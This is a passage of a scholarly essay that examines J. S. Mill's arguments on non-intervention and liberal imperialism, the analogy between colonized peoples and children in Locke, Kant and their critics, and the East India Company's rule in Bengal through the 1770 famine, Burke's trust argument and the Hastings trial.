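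Mill considered the objection that people cannot learn the virtues of free citizens under tyranny, and so must be free before they can become fit for freedom. He accepted that this would settle the matter if intervention made them free, but he denied that it did. His evidence was the historical generalization that no people had ever stayed free except by its own determination. He did not test this against cases in which foreign help had worked, such as the French soldiers and ships that helped the Americans win their independence, though he could have answered that the Americans were already fighting for themselves.

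He allowed several exceptions:

- Protracted civil war: where neither side can win soon, or the stronger can hold down the weaker only by great cruelty, neighbouring powers may demand that both accept a compromise.
- Foreign rule: a people may be thoroughly fit for freedom and still lose to a much stronger foreign army, so the result of the fighting is no test of fitness.
- Counter-intervention: if one power sends troops to help a government crush its people, another may step in to restore the balance.
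- Self-defence: a country threatened by despots may support their opponents. If it defeats a despot who attacked it, it may refuse to make peace with him.

His example of counter-intervention was Hungary, which rose against Austria in 1848. Mill doubted that England should have joined the war, although he thought Austrian rule was partly foreign. But when the Hungarians seemed likely to win in 1849, Russia sent an army to help Austria defeat them. Mill thought England should then have threatened to fight on the Hungarian side, at least if France had joined it. "Intervention to enforce non-intervention is always rightful," he wrote, though not always prudent.

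Mill thought international rules did not apply to peoples he called barbarians, for two reasons. First, such rules depend on reciprocity, and he believed barbarians could not be relied on to keep any rule. Second, he believed they were still at a stage when it was likely to benefit them to be "conquered and held in subjection by foreigners". In his view, they had no rights as a nation except to treatment that would fit them to become one as soon as possible, though ordinary morality between people still protected them as individuals.

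### Does the argument about freedom undercut the argument for empire?

If freedom given by outsiders does not last, it is hard to see how an empire can end by giving its subjects self-government. Mill's answer was that struggle teaches public spirit to people who already know how to obey a law and work steadily, and that outsiders could teach those earlier lessons. The two arguments would then apply to different stages of a people's development and would not conflict.

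This answer may work for the "savage" peoples of chapter 2, but it does not work for India. Mill distinguished peoples who still needed the discipline of despotism from peoples who had learned it too well and had no source of improvement of their own. He placed most of Asia in the second group. He thought these peoples lacked energy, yet in chapter 3 of *Considerations on Representative Government* he argued that despotism destroys energy. Even under a perfect despot who governed wisely and oppressed nobody, he wrote, people would become passive, because they would have no reason to think about public affairs and would stop caring about a country they could do nothing for. He concluded that in any country with some civilization, a good despotism does more harm than a bad one. Mill himself compared good government imposed on people in spite of themselves to freedom brought by foreign arms,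 and said it would last no longer than such freedom usually does.

Mill was therefore recommending for India the same kind of rule that he thought had caused its problems. He could avoid this contradiction only by imagining an unusual despot, one who allows a free press, local self-government and elected councils. Mill discussed such a ruler and saw that these reforms would lead to public opinion turning against him on something, and that he would then have to give way or suppress it. Mill also thought that any real education makes people want to control their own affairs.

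On this account, a successful empire produces subjects who demand its end, and the struggle to win independence makes them fit for freedom. The account is consistent, but it implies that imperial officials should have treated the first serious demand for self-government as a sign that their work was nearly done. Few of them would have accepted that, and Mill did not draw this conclusion himself. He expected Indians to govern themselves one day but set no date, and he did not think them ready for an elected legislature.

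### Oudh, judged by both arguments

Mill's example was Oudh (now usually spelled Awadh), a rich state on the Ganges plain. In 1801 its ruler signed a treaty under which the Company would defend him with its troops and he would reform his administration on British advice. Mill acknowledged that the troops freed the ruler from the fear of rebellion and invasion, which he said had been the only restraint on Indian princes, and that the government became extortionate and feeble. He wrote that for half a century the British complained and sometimes threatened, but did nothing. They annexed the state in 1856, which Mill called a "criminally tardy discharge of an imperative duty".

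If Oudh had been in Europe, its ruler would have been a native tyrant upheld by foreign arms. Mill held that a government which needs foreign soldiers to make its own people obey "ought not to exist", and that those who supply the soldiers are generally fellow despots. The remedy would have been to withdraw the Company's troops, keep other armies out, and leave the people to deal with their ruler. Mill would not have considered annexation, since he thought it an insult to his readers even to discuss whether annexing a civilized people against its will was wrong.

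The argument for despotism leads to the opposite conclusion. Its premises are that the people of Oudh could not improve their own government, the native ruler would not, and the British could. So the British should take over, and they would keep the right to rule as long as they governed to improve the people and succeeded.

Mill's defense of the annexation depends on whether Oudh was barbarous, and his own account weakens the claim that it was. He said barbarians could not be relied on to keep rules, yet he justified the annexation by the ruler's breach of a treaty, as if Oudh were a state bound by its word. He also wrote that the British government recognized the misrule as its own work. If so, Oudh's incapacity was at least partly a product of British power. A defender can reply that this made Britain responsible for putting things right, but Britain could have done that by removing the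 soldiers who had caused the harm.

The uprising of 1857 was especially strong in Oudh. Landlords and many peasants joined it, and Hazrat Mahal, a wife of the deposed ruler, had her young son crowned in Lucknow, which the British did not fully recapture until March 1858. Mill published his essay in 1859 and did not ask whether these people had shown themselves ready to "brave labour and danger". They were fighting foreign rule, so by his own argument their defeat proved nothing about their fitness for freedom, though he could have objected that they fought for a king and not for free institutions.

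Mill had once been more cautious about annexation. *Tolerant Imperialism* (Tunick 2006) describes the advice he drafted for the Company in the late 1830s, when the government of Oudh was deteriorating. Mill recommended replacing the king with an heir. He thought annexing the last large Muslim state in northern India would be unpopular among prominent Muslims, and that preserving it would show the Company's good faith.

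### Walzer's version

The American political theorist Michael Walzer revived Mill's essay on non-intervention in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), a book shaped by the Vietnam War. He kept Mill's idea that a people must win its own freedom, along with the exception for counter-intervention. He allowed help for a people trying to secede, once it had shown that it was fighting for itself, and he added an exception for massacre and enslavement. One of his examples was India's invasion of East Pakistan in 1971, which stopped mass killing by the Pakistani army. Walzer dropped Mill's exclusion of "barbarians", so his rule protects every political community.

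Walzer could drop Mill's exception for "barbarian" societies because he opposed intervention for a different reason. Mill thought intervention usually failed to benefit people, while Walzer thought a community has a right to work out its own politics, even when it does so badly. This right does not depend on the stage a society has reached.

In *Barbarian Thoughts* (2005), the political scientist Beate Jahn argued that Mill's views on barbarians cannot be set aside as a prejudice, because his theory of international relations rests on a philosophy of history that also justifies imperialism. Jahn is right about Mill, since the same idea of stages of history explains why he thought Hungarians should be left to struggle and Indians should not. Her objection counts less against Walzer, who replaced that philosophy of history with a different foundation.

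### Rival readings of Mill

Mehta charges Mill with putting progress ahead of consent. On Mehta's reading, Mill treated Indians' beliefs and customs as provisional, to be completed under British guidance, and made each person's rights depend on the history of their whole society. There is good evidence for the second point, since the exemption in *On Liberty* applies to societies. Rammohan Roy, a Bengali reformer who edited newspapers, campaigned against the burning of widows and gave written evidence to a parliamentary inquiry in 1831, was plainly capable of free and equal discussion. He would still have lived under despotism because of where he was born, while Englishmen kept their liberty however foolish they were.

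Mill's writing also supports Mehta. He called "Orientals" the most envious of all mankind and wrote that some communities were little above the highest animals.

Tunick replies that Mill was a "tolerant" imperialist. To Mill, civilizing a people meant establishing the rule of law and the kind of cooperation that protects people from famine and disease, not making them English. He opposed teaching the Bible in India's government schools, even to pupils whose families chose it. In 1836 he drafted a despatch defending government support for colleges that taught in Sanskrit and Arabic, against the historian and official Thomas Macaulay, who wanted public money spent on English education. The minister responsible for India overruled Mill. Mill also wanted officials to deal gently with a customary form of banditry, since people could not be expected to give up lifelong habits at once.

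This is strong evidence against the claim that Mill wanted forced assimilation. Tunick goes further and argues that Mill never withdrew the principle of liberty from uncivilized peoples. He relies on a later passage in *On Liberty* about Mormon polygamy in Utah, where Mill wrote that he was not aware that any community had "a right to force another to be civilized". Tunick takes Mill's despotism to mean a government that people have not consented to but that respects their legal rights. This reading is hard to reconcile with Mill's plain statement that his doctrine did not apply to backward societies. Even on Tunick's account, Mill denied Indians a say in their own government, which is what opponents of empire mainly object to.

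*The Self-Extinguishing Despot* (Chiu and Taylor 2011) explains the sentence about the Mormons differently. It argues that Mill thought missionaries could persuade Mormons, so the exemption did not cover them. This reading fits the text better and makes Mill consistent, though it does not make him milder.

They mainly aim to answer Pitts, who held that Mill had only a crude contrast between barbarous and civilized societies. They find in Mill a programme by which a ruler trains a people to replace him, with each institutional reform building a trait that citizens will need. Slavery or serfdom gives way to small farms with secure tenure and fixed rents, which teach foresight and self-control because the farmer keeps whatever he earns above the rent. The ruler then encourages people to resist local tyrants, which also strengthens his own position, and finally summons their representatives to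 advise him.

Chiu and Taylor assemble much of this programme from *Principles of Political Economy*, so it is tidier than anything Mill wrote in one place. They acknowledge its weak point, that a despot has little reason to work for his own removal. Mill thought competition would push native rulers to do so, as when a king gives his subjects rights to weaken the nobles. Foreign rulers have even less reason, and here Mill fell back on the conscience and training of English officials. Yet in *The Subjection of Women* he called it a commonplace that men in general are unfit for power. Chiu and Taylor reasonably ask why he trusted officials with power over foreign peoples when he did not trust husbands with power over their wives.

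Mill wrote that British officials in Bengal had mistaken hereditary rent collectors for landowners and given them the land. The officials had hoped to create landlords like England's, but he wrote that they had created ones like Ireland's. He blamed the mistake on ordinary minds being unable to imagine a society unlike their own. That explanation also casts doubt on the claim that foreigners can guide a people through stages of development that they themselves have not understood.

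In *Liberalism, Diversity and Domination* (2019), the political theorist Inder Marwah argues that critics have oversimplified Mill's idea of civilization. Mill treated civilization as a matter of degree and ranked societies in several respects, so a society could be ahead in one and behind in another. He thought China had order and industry but lacked individuality, and he feared Europe was going the same way. In *Civilization* (1836), he worried that life in an organized commercial society made people lose courage and disappear into the crowd.

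In Marwah's reading, Mill judged societies on several scales, which complicates the gap premise. A nation may be ahead in law but behind in something else its subjects need, so a single ranking cannot show who should teach whom. But Mill did not use these scales when he wrote about rights. In *On Liberty* and the essay on non-intervention, he divides peoples into civilized and barbarian, and those he classes as barbarian lose their right to independence however well they do on industry or order.

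In *J. S. Mill's Anti-Imperialist Defence of Empire*, Beaumont and Li (2022) argue that Mill approved of paternal rule over a people already conquered but rejected wars of conquest launched for that people's good. On their reading, he thought conquest had to begin as a response to attack, and when he wrote that barbarians would probably benefit from conquest, he did not mean that anyone ought to conquer them. Mill's essay on non-intervention supports this reading. In it he called an aggressive war for an idea as criminal as a war for territory, and he described the British in India as drawn into conquest by the need for security.

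The distinction gives less protection than it seems to. Beaumont and Li accept that Mill thought civilized states justified in dealing peacefully with distant peoples, even though this made defensive wars more likely. A trading company that sets up forts on a foreign coast will sooner or later be attacked, and it can then conquer in self-defence and stay for the good of the conquered. Mill could also justify taking over some Indian states. In a letter of 1866 he distinguished native dynasties from those founded by conquest, and he opposed letting a conquering dynasty prolong itself by adopting an heir. Beaumont and Li suggest that he could see action against such dynasties as counter-intervention on behalf of their subjects. This makes him more consistent, but replacing one foreign ruler with another is far from what he wanted for Hungary.

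### Mill's late worry about settlers

Mill had long distrusted his countrymen abroad. In chapter 18 of *Considerations on Representative Government*, he wrote that people who went to a dependency to make their fortunes had the feelings that absolute power inspires without its sense of responsibility. His distrust grew after 1865, when Edward Eyre, the governor of Jamaica, put down a rising of black Jamaicans under martial law. Eyre's forces killed more than four hundred people and flogged hundreds more. Mill led the committee that tried, without success, to have Eyre prosecuted for murder.

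New Zealand troubled Mill in a different way, because its colonists already governed themselves. Duncan Bell and the political theorist Katherine Smits have both studied his writing on settler colonies from these years, when British troops and colonists were fighting Māori over land. According to Bell, Mill still supported settlement but had grown melancholy about it as he saw how violently colonists treated the people whose land they wanted.

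Mill asked whether each people was ready to govern itself, and by his standard British colonists plainly were. But his theory had not prepared him for colonies that contained more than one people. When Britain handed power to the settlers, it kept its promise to those it considered civilized but abandoned its duty as trustee to everyone else. Chiu and Taylor note that in Jamaica Mill insisted on self-government by the whole population, not by a small white minority. By that standard, the self-government Britain had already granted in Australia and New Zealand was a failure of trusteeship, since it put Aboriginal people and Māori under the rule of those with most to gain from their land.

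## Is a people like a child?

In a single passage, Mill exempted children and "backward states of society" from his principle of liberty, as though for the same reason. The incapacity premise gets much of its plausibility from this comparison. Nearly everyone accepts that adults may overrule children for the children's own good. If a people can be immature in the way a child is, an empire might be permitted to rule that people for its own good.

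### Why parents may rule children

The classic liberal account of parental power is in Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke wrote against Sir Robert Filmer, an English royalist who derived the authority of kings from the authority God gave Adam as a father. Locke therefore had to explain a father's authority over his son without conceding that a king has the same authority over his subjects.

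Locke held that a person is free when he can understand the law he lives under and direct his actions by it. Small children cannot do this, so someone has to decide for them. He wrote that children are not born in a full state of equality, "though they are born to it". Parents have power over children because they have a duty to look after them. Locke compared this power to swaddling clothes, which loosen as the child grows. If anyone asked when his son would be old enough to be free, he wrote, he would answer "just when his monarch is of age to govern". English law ended parental power at twenty-one at the latest.

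He also set limits on a father's authority. A father has no power over his child's life, or over property the child has earned or received from others. A father who stops caring for his child loses his authority, and a foster-father who takes in an abandoned child acquires it. If a father dies without naming a guardian, the law appoints one. Only people who never come to reason remain under the government of others for life.

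In a later chapter of the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke blamed great mistakes about government on the confusion of three kinds of power.

| Power | Over whom | Source | For whose good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parental | Children who cannot yet reason | Nature, through the duty of care | The children's |
| Political | Adults with property of their own | Consent | The subjects' |
| Despotical | Aggressors captured in a just war | Forfeiture of their own lives | The master's |

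Liberal imperialists defended power over adults, for the adults' good, without their consent. Locke's scheme has no place for it.

### The analogy as an argument

To say that a people resembles a child is not yet an argument. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Children cannot yet judge well enough to run their own lives.
2. For that reason adults may govern them without their consent, for their good, until they can.
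3. Some peoples cannot yet judge well enough to run their common affairs.
4. For the same reason a more advanced people may govern them without their consent, for their good, until they can.

The conclusion follows only if adults have authority over children because children have poor judgement. The philosopher Tamar Schapiro rejects this explanation in *Childhood and Personhood* (2003). She distinguishes the view that children make bad choices from the view that their choices are not yet fully their own, because their will is still forming. She argues that making bad choices is not enough to put someone under another's authority, since adults keep the right to choose badly. An illiterate adult may refuse reading lessons, and an injured adult may refuse treatment that would save his life.

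The evidence that imperial writers offered was nearly all about bad choices, such as superstition, corrupt courts and neglected farmland. If Schapiro is right, no amount of this evidence could show that a people is like a child. A defender of imperial rule would need the much stranger claim that the choices of a grown Bengali merchant were not really his. The colonizers' practice contradicted this claim. Schapiro points out that adults respond to a child's misdeeds with instruction more than with blame, but British courts in India held adults fully responsible, enforcing contracts against them and hanging them for murder.

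A utilitarian can reply that good results are what justify parental authority too. Schapiro does not try to refute this view, but she notes that a utilitarian then needs some reason why foolish adults at home should keep their freedom. If Mill was right that adults in London usually know their own interests best, he needed a special argument to deny that adults in Lucknow do.

A defender can also apply Schapiro's stricter test to the people as a whole. Where rival armies are fighting and nobody can decide anything for the country, there may be no common will to override, and an outsider who steps in is like a doctor treating an unconscious patient. This is the best form of the analogy, and it roughly fits Algeria as Tocqueville describes it in his letters. But it justifies little imperial rule, because most conquered peoples already had governments, and where there was none, the justification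 ends once the people form one, as Abd-el-Kader's followers soon did.

### A people already contains adults

A small child left alone would die, but the peoples that Europeans conquered had fed themselves and settled their own disputes for centuries. Their adults exercised the parental power that Locke described over their own children. In the sixteenth century, the Dominican friar Bartolomé de Las Casas argued that the Indian nations of the Americas had matched or surpassed the ancient nations in good laws and customs. He ranked the people of Peru above the Babylonians and the English in their marriage customs, and knew of no people who chose their kings better.

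The defender's best reply is that competent people can still have an incompetent state. A country can be full of capable farmers and merchants and still have no court that can bind a prince and no treasury that keeps honest accounts. That was true of many states, including some in Europe. But this reply gives up the comparison with children, because a parent's authority comes from the child's lack of understanding. Capable adults can copy the institutions they lack, as Japan did.

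### Growing up follows a known course

Every adult who judges a child has been a child, and the normal course of childhood is familiar from countless examples, so Locke could end parental power at a fixed age, twenty-one. Eighteenth-century theories of progress generalized from a few histories, above all Europe's, and the theorists had never watched one society raise another to maturity. Mill thought some societies had stopped halfway. Because a people has no fixed age of maturity, its guardian has no deadline for giving up power.

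In a footnote to his 1793 book on religion, Kant objected to clever men who said that a people struggling for civil freedom was "not yet ripe for freedom". He argued that people ripen only by using their powers, which they can do only when they are free. He admitted that their first attempts would be crude, and often more painful and dangerous than life under someone else's care. He noted that the same thing was said of serfs and of anyone who wanted freedom of belief. Europeans had long said this of one another, and they had often been wrong.

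A defender can answer that children also learn by practising under supervision. Schapiro describes a father who lets his two-year-old daughter choose her pyjamas, but not ones too thin for a cold night. An empire could similarly start with town councils and hand over larger powers later. Kant objected to the principle that a ruler's subjects were essentially unfit for freedom, but he did not protest when rulers constrained by circumstances postponed it far into the future. The political theorist Robert Taylor argues that Kant consistently supported enlightened absolutism as part of a transition to democratic self-government, begun by the monarch himself.

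Taylor reads Kant as more patient with tutelage than Kant's footnote suggests, but this reading concerns a king and his own subjects. Kant denied that bringing culture to a people could justify conquering it, so his patience with existing rulers does not entitle anyone to become a ruler abroad. His belief in progress does not do so either. In *Idea for a Universal History* (1784), he suggested that human capacities develop over many generations, but he thought nature had meant human beings to produce everything beyond their animal existence for themselves.

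### Affection and equality

Locke trusted parents with so much power partly because he thought God had given them tenderness towards their children. He saw little danger that they would be too severe. A colonial official had no such bond with the people of his district, and he usually left after a few years.

A defender of empire can say that schoolteachers and guardians rightly govern other people's children. Locke also holds that a foster-father gains authority simply by caring for a child, so an empire that cares for its subjects might seem to gain authority in the same way. But the foster-father takes in a child whom nobody is looking after, and a guardian answers to the law that appointed him. Conquerors appointed themselves, and they usually drove out the existing rulers.

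Affection would not have been enough to justify such rule. In *Child in the Moral Order*, Schrag (1977) imagined an explorer's report on the Namuh, a society in which T's rule over D's, though the two classes often seem fond of each other. Schrag expects almost every writer on ethics since Kant to condemn such a society despite this fondness. But "Namuh" is "human" spelled backwards, and the D's look very much like children. The explorer has heard that D's are eventually emancipated, but in two months he sees it happen only once, and he considers that D a freak because the D already looked like a T. The explorer has been looking at childhood if every D becomes a T in time, and at a caste if hardly any do.

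European empires rarely emancipated their subjects the way the law emancipates a child who comes of age. The closest British case in India was Mysore, which the East India Company took over in 1831 on grounds of misrule and Britain returned in 1881 to an Indian prince who had just turned eighteen. Britain could set a date because it was waiting for the prince, rather than a people, to grow up. It kept the power to intervene after the handover.

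The defender can reply that a people becoming independent is like a child leaving home, which Locke's grown son may also do. In principle, this answers the complaint that colonial subjects would never join their rulers as equals, but in practice it makes the analogy depend entirely on the exit premise.

### Who makes the diagnosis?

Imperial rulers had powers over their subjects that parents do not have over children. They judged whether their subjects were fit to govern themselves, and they also collected the taxes, whereas a parent does not decide whether someone is a child and, under Locke's rules, cannot take the child's property for himself.

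The Spanish humanist Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, who defended the conquest of the Americas, showed how far a judge with a stake in the verdict could bend the evidence. In *Concerning the Just Cause of the War Against the Indians* (1547), he described a people who held all their property from their kings, paid very high taxes and obeyed. He thought their obedience was a sign of a "servile" soul precisely because they gave it willingly and not under the pressure of arms. Another observer might have seen a working state, and if they had rebelled, Sepúlveda could have called them lawless. Las Casas, by contrast, took the Peruvians' respect for their kings' succession as evidence of political skill.

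A ruler can also create the incapacity he reports. *An Answer to the Question*, Kant's 1784 essay on enlightenment, describes guardians who make their livestock dumb, keep them harnessed to a go-cart, and then warn them how dangerous it is to walk alone. Kant wrote that they would learn to walk after a few falls. But someone who has never had the chance to try "is actually incapable of using his own understanding", and Kant thought most men and all women had been frightened out of trying. A visitor who tested such people would find the incapacity premise true, even though the guardianship had caused the incapacity. Mill's account of Oudh comes close to describing this.

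A surgeon who earns money by operating may still be right that a patient needs the operation. Likewise, the ruler's interest is a reason to give his testimony less weight, but it does not show that he is wrong. A patient can ask another surgeon, though, and a defender of empire would similarly need evidence from people who gained nothing from foreign rule. Kant's own alternative was to let the public argue freely. He thought a public with that freedom would almost inevitably enlighten itself, though slowly, and he warned that revolutions replace old prejudices with new ones.

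### Paternal government

Suppose that the ruler has none of these faults and sincerely wants his subjects to be happy. In *On the Relationship of Theory to Practice in Political Right* (1793), Kant called such a government "the greatest conceivable despotism". Its subjects have to rely on the ruler's judgement about how they ought to be happy, and on his kindness to want them to be happy at all. They have no rights under a purely paternal government, whereas an ordinary tyrant violates rights that his subjects do have. According to the summary in the Kant Lexicon's *Despotism*, the despot treats the country as his property and the citizens as children, while a "patriotic" ruler lets them determine their own happiness.

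Kant was discussing people "capable of possessing rights," but he held that the right to freedom belongs to each member of a commonwealth as a human being, and he did not add a test of civilization. A defender of imperial rule would therefore misuse the phrase by claiming that some peoples are not yet capable.

### Kipling's half child

The best-known statement of the analogy is "The White Man's Burden", a poem the English writer Rudyard Kipling published in February 1899 to urge the United States to take control of the Philippines, which Spain had just agreed to give up. Kipling called the Filipinos "half devil and half child". In the poem, they need care because they are half child, and providing it will require "savage wars of peace" because they are also half devil.

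Kipling's poem contains several of the six premises. Americans are to feed the hungry and end sickness, which is the benefit premise, and to work for another's gain, which is the trust premise. But the Filipinos do not grow up. Their rulers coax them slowly "toward the light", and when the goal is near, sloth and folly ruin the work. The only people who come of age in the poem are the Americans, whom Kipling tells to "have done with childish days" and earn the judgement of their peers. He also warns them to expect blame from those they improve and hatred from those they guard. A reader who accepts this will take any Filipino complaint as a child's ingratitude, so no complaint could count as evidence that the rule was bad.

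Some opponents of annexation also accepted the incapacity premise. Benjamin Tillman, a senator from South Carolina, read stanzas of the poem to the Senate on 7 February 1899 as an argument against keeping the islands. He said that Filipinos were "not ready for liberty as we understand it", and that forcing an unsuitable civilization on them would only degrade them. His position was consistent because he denied the benefit premise.

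### Is this the fundamental wrong of colonialism?

Schapiro (1999), in *What is a child?*, observes that treating someone like a child is on the face of it wrong unless the person really is one. Agrawal and Buchanan (2025), in *The Fundamental Wrong of Colonialism*, argue that colonizers regarded the colonized as incapable of managing their own affairs, like minors or mentally incompetent adults. They call this the "nonautonomy assumption" and consider it colonialism's fundamental wrong because it facilitated the other most serious ones, which they identify as severe economic injustice and practices of humiliation. Other philosophers emphasize the loss of collective self-determination, but Agrawal and Buchanan think denying people's autonomy is more basic than denying them political self-management. The denial of autonomy can also outlast independence, which they think helps explain why people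 still speak of neocolonialism.

Daniel Weltman (2026), in *What Is (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism*, replies that their rivals were answering a different question. Those philosophers wanted to know whether colonialism would be wrong even in a benign form, without the killing and the theft, so it is no objection that their answers leave out humiliation. He then argues that a fundamental wrong should be present in typical, terrible cases of colonialism, and offers three in which he finds no such assumption, at least at the start:

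- Virginia: James I's charter to the English colonists reserved for him a fifth of the gold and silver they mined. It called the inhabitants "Infidels and Savages", but let the colonists issue a coin for trading with them, which treats them as people able to bargain.
- Algeria: France invaded in 1830 on the pretext that the ruler of Algiers had struck its consul in the face. A blow from someone whom the French thought childlike would have been less of an insult.
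- Korea: Japan wanted to protect itself by controlling its surroundings and to play a larger part in the world. Its colonial government clashed with Japanese settlers because it treated Koreans as potential citizens and not as barbarians.

Some of these cases are stronger than others. The Virginia charter also expressed the hope of bringing the inhabitants in time to "a settled and quiet Government", which implies that they did not have one. In Algeria the ruler struck the blow, and the French could hold him responsible while thinking his subjects incapable. Korea is better evidence, although the word "potential" allows for a long wait and the settlers did hold the view that Agrawal and Buchanan describe.

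Weltman needs only one good case, but his qualification about the start of colonial rule matters more than he suggests. Tocqueville's version of the incapacity premise dates from seven years after the invasion of Algeria. If that sequence is common, conquerors came for land, security or prestige and judged their subjects childlike only once they needed a reason to stay. In that case, Agrawal and Buchanan's account explains poorly how colonialism began. It fits liberal imperialism much better, because conquerors need the nonautonomy assumption if they claim to rule for their subjects' own good, but not if they want gold.

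## Could the East India Company be trusted to rule for its subjects' good?

The East India Company went to India to make money for its shareholders, but by 1783 it governed some thirty million people. Its rule is therefore a hard test of the trust premise, which requires a foreign ruler to govern for the good of people who cannot remove it. Between 1773 and 1858 Parliament tried repeatedly to hold the Company to that standard. Edmund Burke and John Stuart Mill both spent years reading the Company's papers, and they came to opposite conclusions about who should control it.

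### How a trading company came to govern Bengal

Elizabeth I chartered the Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia. Its shareholders, known as proprietors, elected twenty-four directors, who ran the business from London. The directors sent orders to governors and councils at Calcutta, Madras and Bombay, but these took about six months to arrive. The Company also had its own army, mostly Indian soldiers under British officers.

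After its victory at Plassey, that army defeated the Mughal emperor and his allies in 1764. The next year the emperor granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. In return the Company promised him £260,000 a year, which it soon stopped paying. The nawab, Bengal's Indian ruler, kept his courts. Romesh Chunder Dutt, an Indian retired from the colonial civil service, wrote in his *Economic History of British India* that the Company took the profits while its employees bullied the nawab's officers and used his courts for their own ends.

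Europeans had previously paid for Bengal's cloth largely in silver. The Company could now buy it with Bengal's own taxes, and called these purchases its "investment". It collected about £20 million in the six years after the grant and, after deducting the costs of collection, sent nearly a third of the money out of the province. Harry Verelst, the governor, counted exports of £6.3 million in 1766–68 against imports of £0.6 million. He warned the directors that no country could bear such a loss for long, and that they could not hope to raise the land tax much further.

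Some of the harm came from employees who defied London. The directors forbade them to trade privately inside Bengal in 1764, 1765 and 1766, but they carried on. Yet more obedient employees would have made things worse for Bengal's weavers. In 1769 the directors themselves told their officials to encourage Bengal's raw silk and discourage its silk cloth, because British weavers resented the competition. They also wanted silk-winders to work in the Company's factories and not at home.

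### The famine of 1769–70

Food was already expensive early in 1769, and the rains ended too early that autumn. In November the council at Calcutta warned the directors that revenue would fall, but proposed no relief. By May 1770 it was reporting that more than a third of the people in the once-rich district of Purnea had died.

The councillors later estimated that about a third of Bengal's population, some ten million people, had died. The Environment & Society Portal gives ten million as an upper figure, and Borah, in *The Total History of the Bengal Famine of 1769-70*, accepts roughly that number. But nobody had counted the population beforehand, and the historian Rajat Datta has argued from district records for a toll of only one to two million.

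Drought caused the harvest to fail, and droughts had killed people under Indian rulers too. The conduct of the Company's officials once they knew that people were starving bears more directly on the trust premise. Gross revenue fell only from £3.8 million in 1768–69 to £3.3 million in each of the next two years. In September 1770 the council wrote that it was happy that collections had "fallen less short than we supposed they would". Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, reported that net revenue in 1771 had exceeded that of 1768, although at least a third of the inhabitants were gone. He explained that officials had "violently kept up" the revenue to its old level. They did this partly by charging survivors the tax of neighbours who had died or fled.

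Agents of the Company's employees also bought up grain to sell at famine prices, and forced farmers to sell the seed for the next harvest. Even Tunick, who defends Mill's kind of imperialism, accepts that the Company's rice monopolies helped bring on the disaster. The directors were indignant and demanded that the profiteers be punished as an example, but Dutt found no sign that they lowered the land tax, the part of the policy that brought them money.

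This is strong evidence against the premise that imperial rulers can be trusted to govern for their subjects' good, because the officials had to choose between the revenue and the people and knew what the consequences would be. But it concerns only one regime, and a defender can reply that Parliament had not yet tried to control it.

### Parliament steps in

Parliament acted after the Company, unable to pay its debts, asked the government for a loan in 1772. Borah traces the wider financial crisis of that year to the famine, although most accounts begin with the failure of a London banker. The loan came with conditions, and Parliament gradually dismantled the Company over the next eighty-five years.

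| Year | What Parliament did | What the Company still had |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Set up a governor-general and council in Bengal and a Supreme Court at Calcutta | Trade, army and government |
| 1784 | Created a Board of Control, through which ministers could overrule the directors on government | The same, with most appointments |
| 1813 | Ended its monopoly of trade with India | Government, army and the China trade |
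| 1833 | Ended its trade altogether and fixed its dividend, payable from Indian taxes | Government and army |
| 1853 | Opened the civil service to competitive examination and cut the number of directors | The same, without its main patronage |
| 1858 | Transferred the government to the Crown | Its dividend |

Three of the four councillors appointed under the Act of 1773 came from England, and they were soon fighting with Hastings, now governor-general. In 1775 Nandakumar, a Bengali official, accused Hastings before the council of taking bribes. Within months the new Supreme Court had tried Nandakumar for an old forgery and hanged him under an English statute. Historians still disagree about whether Hastings was involved. Burke thought that, whoever had arranged it, the hanging had shown Indians what happened to a man who complained.

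### Burke's argument that power is a trust

In 1783 the politician Charles James Fox proposed handing the Company's powers to commissioners named by Parliament. His opponents objected that this would violate the Company's chartered rights. In *Mr. Burke's Speech, On the 1st December 1783*, Burke answered that Magna Carta was a charter to restrain power, while the Company's was a charter "to establish monopoly, and to create power".

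Edmund Burke granted that the Company had honestly bought its privileges. But he held that because human beings are naturally equal, any power that some hold over others is artificial and ought ultimately to be used for the benefit of those under it. He called such power "in the strictest sense a trust". Any trustee must account to someone for his use of power, and loses that power if he departs far enough from the trust's purpose. The Company had received its power from Parliament and therefore had to answer to Parliament, which had sold it "our authority, not our control".

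Burke thought abuse justified taking the power to govern away from the Company only if the matter was important and the abuse was great, habitual, and beyond the Company's power to cure. He argued that the Company could not cure its abuses because of why people bought its shares. A director's shares brought him about £160 a year, but his son in Bengal might sell a single contract for £40,000. People therefore bought shares for the votes, and used the votes to protect friends and relations who were making fortunes in India. In 1782 the House of Commons resolved that the directors should recall Hastings. The directors agreed after months of inquiry, but the shareholders, without looking at a single paper, ordered them to reverse the decision. Burke concluded that the employees in India were now choosing the directors. He thought shareholders who cared only for their dividends would have been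 a better check, because they would at least have stopped their employees from stealing.

He also argued that this conquest did more harm than earlier ones because the English sent boys who wanted to get rich quickly and go home. India's previous conquerors had settled there, so their fortunes rose and fell with the country's.

Burke's argument does not depend on the claim that Indians were unable to govern themselves. He described them as "a people for ages civilized and cultivated" and compared their princes to the rulers of the German states. He argued only that those who already held power had a duty to the people they ruled, which gives nobody a right to conquer. The duty also applies to Parliament, whose authority he called a trust as well. Burke accepted that Britain and India ought to separate if Britain could find no way to govern India well without corrupting its own government.

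Burke's conclusion leaves a gap, because Indians could not take their trustee to court, as the beneficiaries of a trust can in ordinary English law. They had to rely on Parliament to act for them, which left thirty million people dependent on British politics. Fox's bill passed the Commons but failed in the Lords because George III, who was quarrelling with his ministers, had let it be known that he would regard its supporters as his enemies.

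### The trial of Warren Hastings

Burke then tried to enforce the trust against Hastings, who came home in 1785. The Commons voted to impeach him in 1787, and his trial before the House of Lords opened in February 1788. The main charges concerned his demands on the ruler of Benares, his part in seizing the treasure of the begums of Oudh (the nawab's mother and grandmother), and his taking of presents.

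On Burke's account, Hastings set out to fine the ruler of Benares as much as half a million pounds because the Company needed the money. The ruler was driven out and his subjects rebelled. The soldiers shared the captured treasure among themselves and refused even to lend it to Hastings. Hastings pleaded necessity, and argued that he had exercised the arbitrary power that Indian rulers had always held. Burke called this a "geographical morality", by which an act that was wrong in England became right in Asia.

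The trial lasted seven years. Crowds had fought for tickets at the start, but only twenty-nine peers voted in April 1795, and they acquitted Hastings on every charge. Burke was a prosecutor, and he exaggerated. He had told the Commons that the Company had never made a treaty it did not break. Hastings's supporters could point out that ministers were assuring Parliament that Bengal had never been happier.

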